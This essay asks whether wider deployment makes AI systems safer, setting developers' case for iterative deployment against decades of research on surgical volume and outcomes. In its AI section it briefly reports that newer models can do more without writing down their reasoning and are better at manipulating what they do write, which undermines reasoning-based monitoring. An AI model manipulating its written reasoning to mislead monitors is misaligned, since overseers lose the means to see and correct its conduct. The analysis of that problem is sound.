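# Does more deployment volume make AI systems safer?

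## The claim that use makes AI safer

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI system in stages and using what the developer learns at each stage to change its safeguards and later models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended the practice since at least 2020. The usual argument is that people will use an AI system in ways the developer can't foresee through laboratory testing, and that the developer makes its systems safer by learning from the failures that follow. The strongest version of this argument implies that a developer with a billion users should end up with a safer product than an equally careful developer with a thousand.

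Researchers have tested a similar claim in medicine since 1979. They usually find that patients are less likely to die when their hospital or surgeon does more operations, but they disagree about why. For AI, the cause is just as open to dispute, and so is whether the pattern exists.

### What the developers have said

In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside companies access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives. Access was through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send text to the model while the model stays on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI (2020) listed money as the first reason for this arrangement. It also cited safety, saying that because nobody could predict what people would do with the models, it felt "inherently safer" to start with a private group of customers and widen access over time than to publish a model it could not withdraw. Staff reviewed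 each application before it went live, and the company expected to refine its list of permitted uses as it gained experience.

Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described insights that its staff "couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". The staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but they caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They also found that academic test sets often missed the risks they were seeing in practice, and they began to build their own.

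OpenAI stated the lesson as a general principle in *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), which called learning from real-world use "a critical component of creating and releasing increasingly safe AI systems over time" and promised to release new systems to a steadily broadening group of people. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's statement about preparing for AI that is generally smarter than humans, expresses the broader view that "more usage of AI in the world will lead to good". The company added that the balance of benefits and dangers could later shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

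OpenAI published the theory behind this in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had at first withheld GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for fear of malicious use. It later attributed that caution to a mistaken view that very capable AI would arrive in one sudden jump and that today's systems were only a rehearsal. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends on that premise, because lessons carry forward only to the extent that the next system fails in ways similar to the current one.

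Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was the first-named writer of its 2022 lessons, complained that the company was rewriting its own history (Fortune, 2025). He said the new post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible proof of immediate danger. His objection is about the burden of proof. A person can believe that release teaches a developer a great deal and still want the developer to show beforehand that it will not cause too much harm.

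In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out" but said it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Altman's principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. That is fair, since OpenAI makes money from wide use. The argument for deployment may still be true, but OpenAI's commercial interest in it makes measurements more necessary.

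In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases, starting with businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This moves part of the safety work to a stage when the model has no public users to learn from. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly has separate safeguards for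 research, internal use and external release.

OpenAI's competitors also learn from use, though they theorise less about it. Google (2026) described reviewing user feedback, usage logs and social media after a launch to find ways to improve its models and to spot misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) introduced a team that identifies misuse, responds to threats and builds defences for the company's Claude models, which have millions of users. A developer could do this kind of monitoring and repair with a thousand users or a billion.

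### Three claims in one

Statements like these tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

1. A small, monitored first release is safer than a large one.
2. Use reveals failures that tests miss.
3. More use lowers the harm done per use.

If a developer releases a system to a small group first, any failure affects fewer people, and the developer can withdraw the system before many others depend on it. This is an argument for little use, at least at first.

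There is also good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. One good example is enough to establish this, and OpenAI's staff had several by 2022. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent one, in which limited use of a long-running model inside the company exposed failures that its tests had not caught. The episode supports both starting small and learning from real use, but it doesn't show whether a thousand times as many users would have made the model any safer.

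Of the three claims, only the third, that more use lowers harm per use, is about volume. To support it, someone has to show that a system with more use causes less harm per use than it would have with less use. Suppose the first ten thousand conversations expose nearly every failure that the developer knows how to fix. Then starting small was wise and real use did reveal what the tests missed, but the developer learns almost nothing from the next hundred million conversations. The first two claims can therefore be true while the claim about volume is false over almost the whole range that matters commercially.

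The closest thing to a measurement in OpenAI's statements is its 2023 report that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. OpenAI credited answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong as a main source of data for the improvement. User reports may well have helped, but the comparison is between two different models and cannot separate the effect of those reports from that of other changes. In the same statement, OpenAI said that its most capable models are easier to steer, which could also explain the improvement. It had also spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it to the public. Factual accuracy is also, at best, an indirect measure of harm.

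Time is a similar confounder. AI systems gain users over the same years that researchers invent better safety methods. A product that became safer as its audience grew might therefore have become safer even if its audience had stayed the same size.

### Rates and totals

Disagreements about whether AI is "getting safer" are often about which number to look at. *Volume* is the number of cases handled in a period, such as operations a year or conversations a month. *Cumulative volume* is the number of cases handled since the start, and it serves as a measure of experience. A chatbot that has held a million conversations a month for a year has a monthly volume of one million and a cumulative volume of twelve million. If the service then loses half its customers, its monthly volume falls, but its cumulative volume keeps rising.

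*Exposure* is the amount of use by which one divides harms to get a rate, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and *total harm* is the product of the two:

total harm = harm rate × exposure

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot holds 100 million conversations a month, and two in every million harm someone. That makes 200 harms a month. If use grows tenfold, to a billion conversations a month, and the developer learns enough from it to halve the harm rate to one in a million, the chatbot will cause 1,000 harms a month. That is five times as many as before, even though each conversation is half as likely to cause harm.

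When use grows by some factor, total harm falls only if the harm rate falls by more than that factor. If use rises tenfold, a 90% cut in the harm rate leaves total harm unchanged. If each tenfold rise in use came with a halving of the harm rate, the developer could truthfully announce a safer product each time while monthly harm rose from 200 to 1,000 to 5,000.

The harm rate and the total harm suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot cares about the rate, while a hospital emergency department or a government has to deal with the total. The total can mislead if the new use replaces something worse, as it would if driverless cars took over journeys from dangerous human drivers. The rate depends on the unit of exposure. If conversations get longer, harm per conversation can rise while harm per message falls, and a developer who chooses the unit after seeing the data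 can usually find one that makes the system look safer.

### From a failure to a lower harm rate

Using an AI system makes it safer only if a failure occurs, somebody notices and explains it, the explanation leads to a change, and the change lasts and reduces harm per use. Any of these steps can fail, and most of the examples come from the developers' own publications.

More use helps most directly by giving rare failures more chances to show up, but only if it includes the kinds of conversation in which they occur. A model released only to businesses will have few conversations with lonely teenagers, however many businesses sign up, so failures specific to those conversations won't show up until a later release.

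Failures may go unnoticed. OpenAI reported catching hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, and in the same post its staff asked what kinds of incidents they might still be failing to detect. A user who believes a fluent wrong answer does not report it. Monitoring also does not automatically improve with practice. One of OpenAI's main tools is to read the reasoning that a model writes out while working toward an answer. Pachocki reported that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write.

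Explaining a model's misbehavior is even harder because, as Pachocki acknowledged, engineers have no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations. Engineers can see a model misbehave without knowing which other situations would trigger the same fault, so they may correct that one case without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI had a related difficulty in its early attempts to measure the social impact of its models, when its internal studies often raised "more questions than answers".

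Even a failure that everyone understands may not be fixed quickly. OpenAI's staff admitted in 2022 that they had been slower to deal with some misuse where the company had no clear policy on it. A company could also delay a fix for less innocent reasons, such as to avoid annoying paying customers.

Changes also lose effectiveness over time. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic warned that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and committed to checking them continually. People who want to get around a safeguard also learn from using the system. And if the developer replaces the model, the old lessons may not apply to the new one. OpenAI's case for release rests on learning from the current system, but it described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

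Finally, a safeguard can stay in place and have little or no effect. OpenAI once capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it thought the danger was long misleading articles. A pilot study with longer outputs then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. This episode also gives some support to the claim that use makes AI safer, since it took real customers to show that the safeguard was nearly useless. Still, anyone who counted new safeguards instead of violations would have recorded the caps as progress.

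If each of the five steps after a failure succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about one failure in three would lead to a lower harm rate. More use does little to improve most of those steps. It produces more failures, and perhaps more complaints, for a team that may be no larger than before. Unless the capacity to investigate grows with use, a tenfold rise in reports can simply lengthen the backlog.

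### Why compare AI with surgery?

Surgery is a useful comparison because people can check the same claim there. Hospitals count operations and record deaths, which nobody can dispute. Thousands of surgeons and hospitals do the same procedures at very different volumes, whereas only a handful of companies run the leading AI models. Researchers have also had decades to learn how raw counts of cases and deaths can be misleading. The comparison is limited because a surgeon's skill stays largely with the surgeon, while a developer can send a correction, or a new fault, to every user overnight. Learning from volume should therefore be more powerful in AI than in medicine, provided that each step from more use to safer systems holds.

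Researchers call it a *volume-outcome relationship* when providers with more cases have better results. The possible explanations for this relationship are what carries over best from medicine to AI. The most appealing is learning by doing, or "practice makes perfect". Another is selective referral, in which good results attract patients, so quality produces the volume. Similarly, a chatbot with a reputation for safety might win contracts from schools and banks. A third is case mix, meaning how difficult or risky the cases are. A busy hospital may treat healthier patients, and a chatbot that spreads from hobbyists trying to break it to families planning dinner will show less harm per conversation even if the model stays the same.

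Scale is the explanation most easily mistaken for learning, because higher volume does cause better results. A large hospital can afford a specialist intensive care unit, and a large AI developer can afford a large safety team. OpenAI said in 2020 that selling access to its models would help pay for its safety and policy work. But in that case users contribute money rather than failures the developer can learn from, and a developer with few users and a rich backer could pay for the same protection.

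## Hospitals and surgeons compared by volume

The simplest way to find out whether busier hospitals do better is to sort many hospitals by how many operations they did over the same few years and compare their death rates. Insurers and governments already keep the records, and most of the medical evidence comes from such comparisons.

*Should operations be regionalized?* (Luft, Bunker and Enthoven, 1979) compared death rates for 12 operations at 1,498 US hospitals. Death rates fell as volume rose for open-heart surgery, vascular surgery, coronary bypass (which routes blood around blocked heart arteries) and removal of prostate tissue through the urethra. Hospitals that did at least 200 of these operations a year had death rates 25% to 41% lower than hospitals that did fewer, after adjustment for case mix. For hip replacement, death rates leveled off at a lower volume, and hospitals that did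 50 to 100 a year had rates almost as low as those that did 200 or more. For some operations, such as gallbladder removal, volume made no visible difference.

The three researchers acknowledged that learning by doing, selective referral or case mix could explain the pattern, but they thought the data supported concentrating certain operations in fewer hospitals whatever the explanation. That goes a little too far, because moving sicker patients to busy hospitals achieves nothing if those hospitals have better results only because they treat healthier people. Sending more patients to them may well save lives if they are busy because they were already good.

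### Medicare's hospitals and surgeons

Birkmeyer, Siewers and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to study 2.5 million operations between 1994 and 1999, covering 14 types of heart, blood-vessel and cancer surgery. They counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days and adjusted for patient characteristics.

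Death rates fell with volume for all 14 operations, but by very different amounts. When surgeons removed part or all of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at the lowest-volume hospitals and 3.8% at the highest-volume ones. For carotid endarterectomy, in which a surgeon clears a neck artery to prevent a stroke, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%.

A small difference in death rates between low-volume and high-volume hospitals can account for more deaths in a common operation than a large difference does in a rare one. In a commentary on *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality*, Hoffman (2002) reported the researchers' estimate that matching the death rates of the highest-volume hospitals at the lowest-volume ones would prevent 314 deaths a year in bypass surgery and only 32 in pancreatic surgery. Both figures hold only if the low-volume hospitals could match those rates with the patients they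 have.

Case difficulty also matters within a specialty. *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,150 Korean children who had heart surgery. In the most complex operations, 23.2% died within 30 days at hospitals with below-average volume and 4.6% at busier ones. In the simplest, the figures were 2.6% and 0.2%. The gap in percentage points is far wider for the complex operations, but the ratio is larger for the simple ones. Claims that volume matters most in difficult surgery usually refer to the gap in points. That is the right measure for deciding where to send patients, but it is wider for difficult operations partly because they have more deaths to prevent.

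A hospital's volume also combines the volumes of its surgeons. Birkmeyer, Stukel and colleagues (2003), in *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States*, tried to separate hospital volume from surgeon volume, using 474,108 Medicare patients who had one of eight operations. For all eight, patients of low-volume surgeons died more often than patients of high-volume surgeons. Their odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) were 1.24 times as high for lung surgery and 3.61 times as high for pancreatic surgery. For aortic-valve replacement, California Healthline's *Mortality Rates Lower Among High-Volume Surgeons, Study Finds* gives death rates of 10.2% for surgeons who did 22 or fewer a year and 6.1% for those who did 42 or more.

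The researchers estimated how much of the hospital effect was due to the surgeons by comparing statistical models with and without each surgeon's volume. If adding surgeon volume halved the apparent effect of hospital volume, they attributed half of that effect to surgeon volume. The table shows these shares alongside the gaps between hospitals from the 2002 study.

| Operation | Gap in death rate, lowest- versus highest-volume hospitals (percentage points) | Share of the hospital effect explained by surgeon volume |
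|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic resection | 12.5 | 55% |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 11.9 | 46% |
| Aortic-valve replacement | 2 to 5 | 100% |
| Planned repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 2 to 5 | 57% |
| Removal of the bladder | 2 to 5 | 39% |
| Coronary bypass | under 2 | 49% |

Dimick, Birkmeyer and Upchurch (2005), in *Measuring Surgical Quality*, suggested why the shares differ. Clearing a neck artery depends almost entirely on the surgeon's skill, and they attributed none of the surgeon effect for that operation to the hospital. Repairing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, also depends on anaesthetists and intensive care. This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't fit aortic-valve replacement well. That operation also needs a large team, yet the surgeon's volume accounted for the whole hospital effect. Busy surgeons mostly work in busy hospitals, so any division of the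 effect between surgeon and hospital is uncertain.

Annual volume is also only a rough measure of experience. At a US Institute of Medicine workshop (proceedings published by the National Academies Press), the vascular surgeon Norman Hertzer pointed out that low-volume surgeons include both the newly trained and veterans cutting down before retirement. The veterans have done a very large number of operations over their careers.

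### What the reviews add

In 2002 Halm, Lee and Chassin reviewed 272 studies and kept 135, mainly for the quality of their methods. About 70% of these found a statistically significant link between higher volume and better outcomes. They had presented an earlier version, covering 88 studies, at the Institute of Medicine workshop. None of those 88 found that higher volume made results worse, and all of the 16 they judged soundest found a significant benefit. In *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery* (2021), Levaillant, Marcilly and colleagues examined 403 newer studies and found a significant relationship in 86.6% of them.

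These tallies are impressive, but Halm and his colleagues warned that researchers and journals may not publish null results. Whether a result is significant also depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect. In the figures that Dimick and colleagues took from Halm's review, only two of eight studies of ruptured aneurysms found a significant link, although the median gap in death rates was 7.9 percentage points. For planned aneurysm repairs, seven of eight studies found a significant link, although the median gap was only 3.3 points. About half the patients with a ruptured aneurysm die, and most hospitals see few such patients, so chance can easily hide a large difference.

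Halm and his colleagues also thought that the gap between hospitals narrows as an operation becomes established. *Hospital Volume and Operative Mortality in the Modern Era*, a later study of more than three million Medicare patients, suggests otherwise. The link between higher volume and lower mortality held for all eight operations studied and grew stronger for five, even as results improved overall. For removal of the oesophagus, the odds of death at very-low-volume hospitals were 2.25 times those at very-high-volume hospitals in 2000–2001 and 3.68 times in 2008–2009.

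*Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery* (Ho, Rama and colleagues, 2026) is an umbrella review, which combines the results of ten other reviews. The odds of death after surgery were 23% to 27% lower at high-volume hospitals and 31% to 33% lower with high-volume surgeons. If 6% of patients die at a low-volume hospital, a 25% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 4.6%.

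The estimates are less precise than they look, because the ten reviews used 110 original studies a total of 273 times, so many patients were counted more than once. Nearly all the reviews were rated critically low in quality on one standard checklist, although they did better on another. High-volume providers were also not clearly safer on every measure. Ho and colleagues found no consistent difference in leaks from the rejoined bowel, permanent stomas or local recurrence of the cancer. *Hospital Volume, Length of Stay, and Readmission Rates in High-Risk Surgery* (Goodney, Stukel and colleagues, 2003) had similarly found that volume was unrelated to readmission for any of the 14 operations in the Medicare data.

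### Bypass surgery and other exceptions

In 1979, coronary bypass was one of the clearest examples of death rates being lower at hospitals that did more operations, but later evidence for this is weak. *Procedural volume as a marker of quality for CABG surgery* (2004) used detailed clinical records of 267,089 bypass operations at 439 US hospitals. The average death rate was 2.66%, and it fell by only 0.07 percentage points for every 100 extra operations a hospital did each year. There was no such relationship among patients under 65 or among low-risk patients. The researchers estimated that closing up to 100 of the smallest centres would have prevented fewer than 50 of the 7,110 deaths.

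*The CABG Surgery Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Marcin, Li and colleagues, 2008) found that in California between 1998 and 2002, each additional 100 bypass operations a year was associated with roughly 4% to 6% lower odds of death. It found no significant relationship in 2003 and 2004, after the state had made reporting compulsory. Public reporting may have pushed weaker hospitals to improve. But the margin of error for 2003 ran from 6% lower odds to 6% higher, which includes effects as large as those in most of the earlier years, so the relationship may have weakened without disappearing.

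A procedure's complexity doesn't perfectly predict whether its outcomes are associated with volume. Hentschker, Mennicken and colleagues (2018), in *Volume-outcome relationship and minimum volume regulations in the German hospital sector*, examined records from all German hospitals for 2005 to 2007. They found a strong association for complex surgery on the pancreas and oesophagus, but not for bypass or for liver, kidney and stem-cell transplants. They also found one for knee replacement, where only about one patient in a thousand died.

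*Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality* challenged the Medicare results most directly. It re-examined bypass, aneurysm repair and surgery on the pancreas and oesophagus in 261,412 American patients. According to Physician's Weekly, volume did not significantly predict death for any of the four, and the patients' own characteristics mattered most. This contradicts even the strongest Medicare results. However, the data covered only 2008, and a single year yields few deaths at each small hospital, so the study does not outweigh the six years of Medicare records.

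The busiest hospitals do not always have the lowest death rates. De León Ayala, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital volume and outcomes of surgical repair*, studied 8,059 patients in Taiwan who had emergency surgery for a tear in the aorta near the heart. They divided the patients into four groups of similar size by hospital volume. The in-hospital death rates, from the lowest-volume group to the highest, were 29.3%, 21.9%, 16.3% and 19.6%.

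The rise at the end came from the second- and third-busiest hospitals in the country. The published totals imply that about 23% of their patients died, compared with 15% at the busiest hospital. When the researchers left those two out and regrouped the rest, the death rate fell steadily from 31.8% to 13.9% as volume rose. But removing hospitals because their results are surprisingly bad will make almost any such pattern look stronger. The top group did more extensive operations, and its patients may have arrived in a worse state. The researchers had no data on how severe each case was, so they could not tell whether the two hospitals had harder cases or gave worse care.

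### Why a clean record can mislead

Small hospitals have so few deaths that their death rates are mostly noise. If each patient has the same probability *p* of dying, independently of the others, then

chance of no deaths in *n* operations = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a hospital does five pancreatic operations a year and has the 16.3% death rate of the lowest-volume Medicare group, its chance of a year without a death is 0.837⁵, or about 41%. A hospital of the same size with a 3.8% death rate would have an 82% chance, so a year without a death is only twice as likely at the safer hospital. After three years and 15 operations, the riskier hospital would still have a 7% chance of having had no deaths, while the safer one would have a 44% chance of having had at least one.

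Bad luck is just as misleading at a small hospital, where one death in five operations gives a death rate of 20%. Small hospitals therefore tend to fill both ends of any league table of death rates. In California in 2004, hospitals each did between 4 and 975 bypass operations, and their death rates ranged from zero to 11.5%.

Individual surgeons are even harder to judge. *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, an analysis of published outcomes for surgeons, reports an average of 48 hip replacements per surgeon and a death rate of 0.4%, or about one death for every five surgeons. Most hip surgeons would therefore have no deaths on their record, whether they were excellent or merely adequate.

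Pooling thousands of patients helps, but less than it would if the patients were unrelated. Patients at one hospital share its surgeons, nurses and intensive care unit, so their outcomes tend to be similar, which statisticians call clustering. With *m* patients per hospital and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the effective number of patients is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If 100 patients share a hospital and the correlation is 0.05, they provide about as much information about the effect of volume as 17 unrelated patients. An analysis that ignores clustering will find statistically significant results too easily.

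The usual remedy is a hierarchical model, which gives each hospital its own baseline risk. Kim and colleagues used one for the Korean children. After they allowed for differences between patients, 14% of the remaining variation in risk was between hospitals. Adding each hospital's location and volume reduced this to 6%, so the two together were linked to more than half of the difference between hospitals. Only eight of the 91 hospitals did more than 40 operations a year, which limits the evidence about high volume, however many children those hospitals treated.

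Researchers also have to decide what counts as high volume. In the studies of pancreatic surgery that Halm reviewed, the cut-off for "low" ranged from 1 to 22 operations a year and the cut-off for "high" from 3 to 200. A hospital doing ten a year could be high-volume in one study and low-volume in another. Levaillant and colleagues found that 80% of studies used only such groups instead of treating volume as a continuous number. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the most striking result can show a threshold that doesn't exist. Marcin and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their cut-offs before the analysis.

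Policymakers have had no firmer basis for setting minimum volumes. The Leapfrog Group, an American coalition of large employers that steers patients towards better hospitals, set its minimum for oesophageal surgery at 7 operations a year in 2000 and raised it to 13 in 2003. It also dropped carotid endarterectomy from its list that year because the volume effect was so small.

Finally, adjustment for patients' risk is only as good as the records. Insurance claims list diagnoses but contain little about how frail a patient was or how advanced the disease had become, so critics suspect that case mix explains the volume effect. Dimick and colleagues replied with the good point that many studies with detailed clinical records also find a volume effect, and that the rigorous studies that find no effect after adjustment find none before it either, so better adjustment isn't what makes the effect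 disappear. It could still change the size of the effect, in either direction, because some busy hospitals attract the hardest cases.

### Choosing one hospital

Even a real difference between groups may be a poor guide to a particular member. Dimick and colleagues cite a study of bypass surgery in which 85% of low-volume hospitals had death rates statistically indistinguishable from the national average, and only 11% of high-volume hospitals were significantly better than it. Some of those low-volume hospitals may have been worse than average but treated too few patients for the difference to be detected. Even so, a patient who chose a hospital by volume alone would often have gained nothing. Someone who infers that a chatbot is safe because it has many users is also judging a provider by volume alone, with far fewer providers to compare.

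Volume is more useful when better measures are unavailable. A hospital's own death count is nearly useless for judging how well it performs a rare and dangerous operation, and Dimick and colleagues argued that volume may then be the most informative measure available. In Halm's workshop review, also from the National Academies Press, most of the better studies of pancreatic surgery implied that one death would be prevented for every 10 to 15 patients treated by a high-volume provider instead of a low-volume one. Arnold Milstein, a medical director at the workshop, agreed that volume should be used cautiously but doubted that anyone present would accept complex treatment at the nearest low-volume hospital.

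Patients can reasonably choose a surgeon by volume without knowing why busy hospitals do better. One study discussed at the workshop found that heart attack patients were more likely to survive at high-volume hospitals. Appropriate treatment, including aspirin and beta-blockers, could explain about a third of that advantage, and low-volume hospitals could provide such drugs without treating more patients. But when the epidemiologist Colin Begg looked for a similar explanation in colon cancer, appropriate use of chemotherapy did not account for the better results at busy hospitals. The unexplained differences could come from practice, better staffing or healthier patients, and comparing hospitals at a single point in time would do little to distinguish these causes.

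## Telling practice apart from reputation and patient mix

A health service can make a mediocre hospital busier by closing the one next to it. If surgeons get better with practice, a smaller share of the hospital's patients should then die. But if hospitals are busy because good results attract patients, the extra patients won't improve its results. Comparing busy hospitals with quiet ones doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have needed other methods.

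One early attempt came from Harold Luft, who had led the 1979 study of 12 operations. In *The volume-outcome relationship* (1987), Luft, Hunt and Maerki analysed 17 categories of patients at more than 900 hospitals. They allowed for cause in both directions by estimating two equations together. In simplified form, these are:

death rate = *a* + *b* × volume + effect of patients' risk

volume = *c* + *d* × death rate + effect of the hospital's size and type

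If *b* is negative, treating more patients lowers the death rate. If *d* is negative, a lower death rate attracts more patients, which is called selective referral. A simple comparison of volumes and death rates mixes *b* and *d* in a single number. Luft and his colleagues found evidence for both effects.

To separate the two, they needed hospital characteristics that affect volume but have no direct effect on deaths. They used the number of appendix operations, the hospital's size, its teaching affiliation and its medical staff. Gowrisankaran, Ho and Town objected in *Causality, Learning and Forgetting in Surgery* (2006) that this works only if a hospital's quality in one procedure is unrelated to its quality in another. That assumption is hard to believe, because a large teaching hospital may keep its patients alive for many reasons besides how many hip replacements its surgeons perform.

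Other evidence suggests that reputation matters. The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?* quotes a review by Barker, Rosenthal and Cram. According to the review, Luft found in 1980 that selective referral had a stronger effect than practice. In 1990, Luft and colleagues found that better hospitals attracted more patients even before anyone published data on quality. In *Localizing Care to High-Volume Centers*, Auerbach attributes such referral to anecdotal knowledge in the community about which centres are better.

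Reputation makes practice look more valuable than it is, but patient mix can make it look less valuable when busy hospitals attract the hardest cases. The two errors can partly cancel, so a researcher who corrects only one may end up with a less accurate estimate.

### Comparing each hospital with itself

Suppose hospital A does 200 operations a year and 2% of its patients die, while hospital B does 50 and 6% die. The next year A does 240 operations and B does 40, but their death rates stay at 2% and 6%. Neither hospital's death rate changed with its volume, so this year's volume doesn't explain the gap between them, even though comparing the two hospitals makes volume look very important.

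Researchers do this for many hospitals at once with *fixed effects*, a method that compares each provider with itself over time:

death rate of hospital *h* in year *t* = αₕ + λₜ + γ × log(volume of *h* in year *t*) + error

The term αₕ is a separate constant for each hospital that accounts for everything lasting about it, such as a good location or an excellent medical school. The term λₜ accounts for whatever changed for all hospitals in a given year, such as a new drug. With both accounted for, γ shows whether a hospital's death rate falls in the years when its own volume rises.

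Hamilton and Hamilton (1997) and Hamilton and Ho (1998) studied patients with broken hips in Canada. In both studies, the volume effect vanished once the researchers compared each hospital with itself. Barker and his colleagues took this as support for selective referral.

A null result from fixed effects is weaker evidence against the benefit of practice than it looks, because the constant αₕ also absorbs any skill the staff built up before the study began. If surgeons keep what they learn, a team that has done a thousand operations will not become dangerous after one year with few operations, and fixed effects will show no benefit from volume even though practice produced the skill. *Variation in Annual Volume at a University Hospital Does Not Predict Mortality* reports a similar null result for pancreatic surgery at one hospital, and it is just as hard to interpret.

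Fixed effects also don't remove changes in reputation. Hentschker and Mennicken (2014) pointed out in *Selective-referral and Unobserved Patient Heterogeneity* that the method deals only with differences in quality that stay the same. If a hospital hires an excellent surgeon and patients hear about it, its volume rises and its death rate falls in the same years, and the researcher wrongly attributes the lower death rate to the higher volume. But that error would create a volume effect where none exists, so it can't explain why the Canadian studies found none.

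### How an instrumental variable works

An experiment would settle the matter. Imagine 40 hospitals that do an average of 100 operations a year, with a death rate of 10%. Each has a small clinic nearby. The government tosses a coin for each hospital and closes the neighbouring clinic if the coin lands heads. A researcher can then work out the effect of volume in three steps:

1. Compare volumes. Hospitals whose neighbour closed now average 150 operations a year, and the others still average 100, a difference of 50.
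2. Compare death rates. They are 8% where the neighbour closed and 10% elsewhere, a difference of 2 percentage points.
3. Divide the difference in death rates by the difference in volumes. Each extra operation a year lowers the death rate by 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 points.

Some hospitals in each group are still busier than others because they have better reputations, but the researcher doesn't use those differences. The coin lands heads as often for good hospitals as for bad ones, so reputation can't explain the gap between the groups. If volume had no effect, the closures would still add 50 operations a year, but the death rate would stay at 10% and the estimated effect would be zero.

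The coin toss is an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects outcomes only by changing volume. It has to change volume substantially. If the closures added only two operations a year, the researcher would divide the difference in death rates by 2 instead of 50, and any chance difference would distort the estimated effect of each extra operation 25 times as much.

The requirement that it affect outcomes in no other way is harder to meet. If the closed clinic's best surgeon moves to the surviving hospital, or its patients are unusually healthy, the death rate will fall for reasons unrelated to practice. Researchers who do the division will then attribute the whole improvement to volume. They can look for such side effects but can never show that they have found them all.

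The estimate also applies only to hospitals whose volume the instrument changed. We can learn little about what would happen at 1,000 operations from an experiment that raises hospitals' volume from 100 to 150.

### Distance and nearby competitors

Governments don't close clinics at random, so researchers have usually used geography instead. Most people prefer a hospital near home, so someone who lives beside a busy hospital is more likely to have an operation there, whether or not it is good.

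In *Optimal surgeon and hospital volume thresholds to reduce mortality*, a study of bypass surgery in Taiwan, Chou, Hwang and Tung (2021) built an instrument from patients' distances to the nearest hospital and to the nearest high-volume one. The instrument is valid only if those distances strongly affect where patients go and are unrelated to anything else that affects their survival. The second condition would fail if, for example, people in remote villages saw a doctor later and arrived sicker. It would also fail in emergencies where a longer ambulance journey can kill.

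In *The Volume–Outcome Effect, Scale Economies, and Learning-by-Doing* (2005), Gaynor, Seider and Vogt looked at the size of each hospital's market instead. They counted the bypass operations, and the hospitals offering them, within a fixed distance of each hospital. A hospital with many heart patients nearby and few competitors will be busy even if its reputation is ordinary. They found that higher volume caused better outcomes, and Gowrisankaran and his colleagues reached the same conclusion for bypass surgery with a related method.

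But the number of competitors may itself depend on quality. An outstanding heart surgery department can drive its neighbours out of the business, which leaves it with few competitors and many patients because it was already good. Hentschker and Mennicken tried to deal with this by also adjusting for local market concentration. That helps if market concentration captures the whole problem, which nobody can verify.

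A German study covered 89,541 patients with broken hips at 1,238 hospitals in 2007. Its instruments for hospital volume were the number of such patients living within 30 minutes of each hospital and the number of other hospitals treating them in that area. Higher volume significantly reduced deaths in hospital. This seems to contradict the Canadian studies of the same injury, but the methods use different variation in volume. Fixed effects use changes within a hospital from year to year, whereas market size mostly reflects lasting differences between places. If skill takes years of steady work to build, only the German method would detect it. But that method is also more easily biased by differences between places that are unrelated to practice, although the researchers adjusted for the type of county.

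In *Scale economies in the health sector*, Rachet-Jacquet, Gutacker and Siciliani (2021) found a different result for planned hip replacements in England. They studied 105,229 patients who had the operation at a public hospital between 2011 and 2016. Only 0.06% of such patients die, so the researchers used patients' own reports of pain and mobility before surgery and six months after it. Patients at busier hospitals did slightly better, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced each hospital's actual volume with the volume predicted from where patients lived. They also found no effect when they compared each hospital with itself over time.

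The difference between the German and English results makes some sense. People who need a planned operation have time to ask which hospital is best, so reputation should explain more of the pattern for them. Patients with broken hips are also often old and frail, and their survival may depend more on how well a hospital handles complications.

Other attempts have also given mixed results. According to Barker and his colleagues, Farley and Ozminkowski (1992) found that the benefit of practice disappeared for bypass surgery after they accounted for selective referral, but remained for some other procedures. Tsai and colleagues (2006) used distance as an instrument and found no significant effect of volume. Instrumental variables use only part of the variation in volume, so the estimates usually have wide margins of error, and many of these studies could have missed a benefit large enough to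 matter to patients.

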